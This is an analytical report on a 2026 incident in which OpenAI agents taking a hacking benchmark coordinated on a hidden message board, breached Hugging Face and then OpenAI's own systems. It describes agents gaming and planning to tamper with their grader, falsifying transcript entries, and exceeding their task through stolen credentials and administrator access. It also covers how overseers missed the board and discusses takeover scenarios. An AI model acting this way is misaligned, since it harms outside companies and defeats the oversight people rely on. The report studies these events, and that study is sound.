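In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test that each was supposed to take alone. They duplicated work, ignored each other's requests and shared a false belief about how the test was graded. The attack is therefore a good case for studying how such mistakes affect a real escalation.

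*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

### An outage and a second message board

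The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified weakness can't be used to get the flag in 30–40% of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate computing environments, but the agents downloaded software from a shared service, Artifactory, where they could also leave text for each other.

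Agents had been using Artifactory this way for two months. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it couldn't reach. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again, but the employees on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

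Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made the service fail, which cut them off from the board. Staff took the service offline on 5 July and replaced it with a fresh copy the next day, which erased the messages. Nothing else in the record comes as close to an internal stop, but it lasted only until people restored the service. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and within about 20 hours of the first runs, some agents were exchanging messages by a different method. The model behind most of these agents was trained while the earlier board existed, so its copies may have learned to look for one.

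| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task posts the first message on what becomes the main board, asking for ideas |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 09:00 | A second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget takes over the first one's research and starts assigning work |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
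| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent finds a first way into Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent gains deeper access, and most traffic on the board now concerns the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

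By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board. The agents got into Hugging Face by using flaws in the company's software together with login credentials that users had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board. Many of the others had tasks they could solve and less reason to look for help. So an escalation can become serious even if only a small share of the agents that could join it do.

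Fifty-three agents posted on the board in the first three hours, but only 23 more in the next three. Growth picked up again on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more batches of agents. The agents recruited one another by leaving messages, but OpenAI supplied the recruits, so the size of the collective depended partly on the company's testing schedule.

### Failures that slowed the agents

The agent that took over on 9 July became the main coordinator, and it wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". The agents even duplicated each other's improvements to the board. One agent created a personal mailbox for replies and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox.

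Agents could post a "hold" to ask others not to touch a shared file or system, but some ignored these requests. One agent asked for a hold, then found that somebody had overwritten code it was about to run. Another announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, then waited only about 40 seconds. Agents could also post under any name. On 13 July, one of them confused two names, accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted.

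False alarms were common in a project to find out how OpenAI graded the test. Agents stopped running when they submitted their answers, so some left behind scripts to report to the board what happened next. Several agents set off their own scripts by mistake and apologised for the confusion.

File sharing was also unreliable. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files on the board and could decode 4,489 of them, or 77%. The rest were incomplete or corrupted, at least in the copy the investigators had. This is only a rough measure of how often sharing failed, because the agents may have been able to read some files that the investigators couldn't, and a file that decodes correctly may still contain code that doesn't work.

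Some mistakes ended an agent's run. In one experiment, agents interfered with the software that carried out their commands, and several volunteer agents suddenly went silent. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the experiment was the cause, but the agents thought it was and called it off.

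None of the most ambitious projects succeeded by 13 July. They were meant to replace the agents' target programs with easier ones, rewrite the records of what the agents had done, or tamper with the grading. The agents built many of the easier programs but never got the test to use one. After two days of attempts and help from a dozen or more agents, the scripts that reported on grading had produced little more than the beginning of a single command. Wijk and colleagues write that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

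These failures wasted a lot of time but removed few agents. The agents also limited their losses by choosing volunteers selectively. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left, or that believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, and pressed them to try the experiments most likely to end an agent's run. When an experiment failed, the collective lost an agent that would soon have stopped anyway.

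### How the agents repaired their coordination

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The rise began after one agent reproduced another's way into Hugging Face and posted the result. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and some began assigning newcomers to parts of the attack. Because over 90% of agents joined, the reproduction number depended almost entirely on how many agents read the board.

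The duplicated work and ignored holds of the previous two days did not affect this, because the newcomers could start from a method that worked. One agent had also checked the method before most of the others relied on it. Checking was easier here than in the teams that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, because an agent only had to try the method and see whether Hugging Face's server responded as expected.

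The agents also fixed some of the faults in the board itself:

- *Mailboxes.* The second agent to invent a mailbox had better luck than the first. A few hours later, others were copying the idea, and by the end of 13 July about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.
- *Ownership.* Agents named one of their number as the owner of a shared file. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, a teammate hesitated to break the rule, announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded a backup. The owner later returned and thanked it.
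- *Signatures.* Within about an hour of the accidental impersonation, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, though at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

Signatures came too late to affect the attack, and 429 messages is a small share of the traffic. But the agents made these repairs themselves, whereas Cursor's engineers had to reorganise their agents when the first design failed.

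Agents also used the board to warn each other after one agent's failure. They sometimes lost recent work when their computing environments reset, and some hoped that a deliberate reset would give them a new target. One agent persuaded another, which had little budget left, to try to cause a reset. The second agent announced its plan and then went silent. Within ten minutes, the others had concluded that it was gone for good and told everyone not to repeat the test. They were much more cautious afterwards, which slowed that project, but only one agent was lost. Without the board, many might have tried the same thing separately.

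Other agents could use what an agent had learned after it stopped running. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

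In rare cases, good coordination held the agents back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but one of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which it did.

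### The mistaken belief behind the attack

The agents had a way to cheat before the attack began. Within an hour of the first message, one suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that the method worked. An agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks.

But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader, which OpenAI was not actually using. Platformer, a technology newsletter, had reported that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but corrected this after the investigation.

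Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and had an AI model label their reasons for joining. According to the labels, 97 joined for information about the grader or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 for shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The model labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

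The agents' unreliability therefore did more to cause the attack than to stop it. If the agents had known how they were being graded, most would have had no reason to target Hugging Face. They would still have cheated, but each could have submitted its flag and stopped. However, the escalation didn't depend on their belief about the grading being false. If OpenAI had graded them the way they believed, they would have had the same motive.

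Other errors on the board didn't last nearly as long. When agents guessed that a shortage of memory caused the resets, others soon reported resets when memory wasn't short, and the theory lost support. When one agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, the others saw that none came then. Agents couldn't check the belief about grading this way, because any agent that submitted a calculated flag stopped running and couldn't tell the others that it had passed. Agents also sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, because they thought the grader would disqualify anyone who had seen it.

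This fits the view that agents correct errors when they get quick feedback and otherwise keep them. It also fits with correlated errors, since copies of one model had read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion. Having more agents on the board meant that more of them repeated the mistake, and none was in a position to discover it.

### What ended the attack

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them. Two batches that OpenAI had launched at different times stopped together, and the agents hadn't been discussing many of them running out of budget at once. But the investigators didn't examine the ends of these transcripts, and they say they don't know the cause. The stoppage was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI says it didn't detect suspicious activity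 until a week later.

The exit removed all eleven agents that the AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity aimed at Hugging Face dropped sharply, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to the exit and partly to a lack of useful results. Hugging Face's systems contained nothing that helped the agents fool the grader. The main coordinator from 9 July had sent agents to check whether these systems also ran the test's target programs, but they found no connection. The coordinator then seemed to give up on Hugging Face, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

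On 13 July, Hugging Face revoked the credentials and shut out the remaining agents. Some misread what had happened. One received an error message, concluded that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

The collective continued after it lost access to Hugging Face. On 13 July, the remaining agents resumed attacking Artifactory and obtained administrator credentials. According to OpenAI, agents then compromised more of its infrastructure and by 19 July had administrator rights over the machines running Artifactory. A later wave of agents also found the message board and adopted the signatures. OpenAI began to contain the activity on 20 July, more than eleven days after the first message on the main board.

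### Stopping, slowing and the ceiling

The board was busiest on 11 July, while the attack was succeeding, and the large drop in activity followed the mass exit. If the agents' own failures had stopped the escalation, activity should have collapsed earlier, before anything outside the collective interfered. The attack might have faded for lack of results if the coordinators had kept running, but they disappeared less than ten hours after the agents gained deeper access. The later attacks on OpenAI's systems suggest that the agents would have moved on to another target.

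This is strong evidence against the claim that failures reliably stop an escalation. But investigators studied this escalation because it had grown, so it doesn't show how often failures do stop one. If ten other groups of agents had exchanged a few messages and given up, probably nobody would have written a report about them. One known example is a message board that agents started about five hours before the main one and that attracted far fewer users.

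The attack better supports the version of the argument in which unreliability slows escalation. The agents took 65 hours to get from the first message to deeper access at Hugging Face, and some of that time went on duplicated work and failed projects. Somebody watching the board could have ended the escalation on 9 July, before the agents had any credentials. Nobody was watching it, even though OpenAI employees had twice seen agents use such a board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents weren't aware of the board and its significance in early July.

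The agents' clumsiness helped Hugging Face detect the attack. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report from November 2026, the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that its security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts. Some looked clumsy, and their number quickly showed that this was not an ordinary human attack. At OpenAI, the outage of 4 July triggered an alert that led staff to the compromised service. Both cases support the slowing version, since the agents' lack of skill or restraint exposed them. But Hugging Face shut the agents out within three days of the first intrusion, whereas OpenAI restored the service and missed the second board for eleven days.

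There is also some evidence for a ceiling. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader they imagined. Wolf says they stole no critical information, and Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* notes that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered anything it offers to the public.

That ceiling was high enough to allow a serious break-in at an outside company. The agents did no worse damage, but we can't tell how much of that was because they were unable to. One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and decided on ethical grounds not to use it that way. Others had no reason to cause damage, because it wouldn't have helped them pass.

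### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. During the first two, they had only about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to contain roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set is much more complete. When they traced 100 random messages, they found the likely sender of 99 in it. But OpenAI kept most events before 26 June and everything after 13 July outside the investigation, and it removed some technical details to protect its intellectual property. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

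The bigger problem is that nobody could read all the material, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. In one case, it left a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, so the investigators worry that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, although about 95% of the participants ran on the other, the internal research model.

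Such an exaggeration would make unreliability look like a weaker brake than it was. It would affect the stories of clever teamwork most. It might also affect the figure of 700 participants, which comes from Sol's labels and includes agents that only searched for credentials. It would hardly affect the number of messages, which the investigators counted with fixed text patterns, or the damage at Hugging Face, which the two companies examined separately.

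The conditions also favoured escalation. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The research model was unusually persistent. One researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they accepted each other's assignments so readily. Agents with small budgets and no such training might have lost touch with each other long before they reached Hugging Face. So the attack shows that unreliable agents can sustain an escalation when they have time, computing power and a shared place to write, but it can't show what they would do without these.

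### Cotra's assessment and its critics

Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion than the report she helped write. Her remark about being more than halfway to an AI takeover was a personal view, and it compared the attack with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. The takeover she has in mind begins inside an AI company, where agents set up a hidden deployment, weaken the systems that could detect it and recruit later, more capable models, while the company hands them more and more of its work. In late August 2026, she expected the best agents to be capable of setting up a hidden deployment within about six months.

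Her comparison is mainly about what agents are inclined to do: how many cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how far they will go to deceive. On these points the change was large, from single agents that altered a test file to hundreds that worked for days on shared projects. She also thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had wanted to fool people and not just a grader. The transcripts do show that they seldom thought about hiding from people, but that leaves us little evidence about how well they could have done it.

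The agents' mistaken belief about grading is a reason to doubt her timeline. Agents in a hidden deployment would have to judge for months, with little feedback, what their developers knew and suspected. These agents were wrong for days about a much simpler question concerning their own test. Better models may avoid this mistake, but her scenario depends most on skills other than those the agents showed on 11 July, when each step quickly worked or failed.

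Others see the attack as less sinister. Infosecurity Magazine calls it reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a method the designers didn't intend, and describes Hugging Face as a shortcut that happened to look useful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor, as described earlier, think known control methods would have prevented the attack.

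These readings are compatible with most of the evidence, and they make a takeover seem further away, because agents that only want to pass a test have no reason to take over a company. But they don't fully explain how the agents treated each other. Some gave up their own chances of passing so that others could learn something, and many shared methods that brought them no benefit. A modest goal can also lead to a large escalation. These agents wanted only to pass, but they didn't know they already could, so they kept looking for more access.

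The agents' incentives may explain why they didn't admit defeat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an article that Fortune published on 16 October 2026, reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it said so or was caught cheating. A failed attempt to cheat therefore didn't lower its mark, and an agent with an impossible task could only gain by trying again. If Knox is right that this was probably one of the causes, a developer could reduce the number of attempts to cheat by penalising cheating more heavily than failure, without making agents any more or less reliable.

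The same article counts more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites. With that many incidents, one could still grow large even if the agents' own failures ended nearly all of them. If each of 100 incidents had an independent 1% chance of growing to the size of the July attack, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. But the count doesn't show how many agents took part in each incident or what stopped them, and we would need to know both to work out how often the agents' own failures end an escalation.
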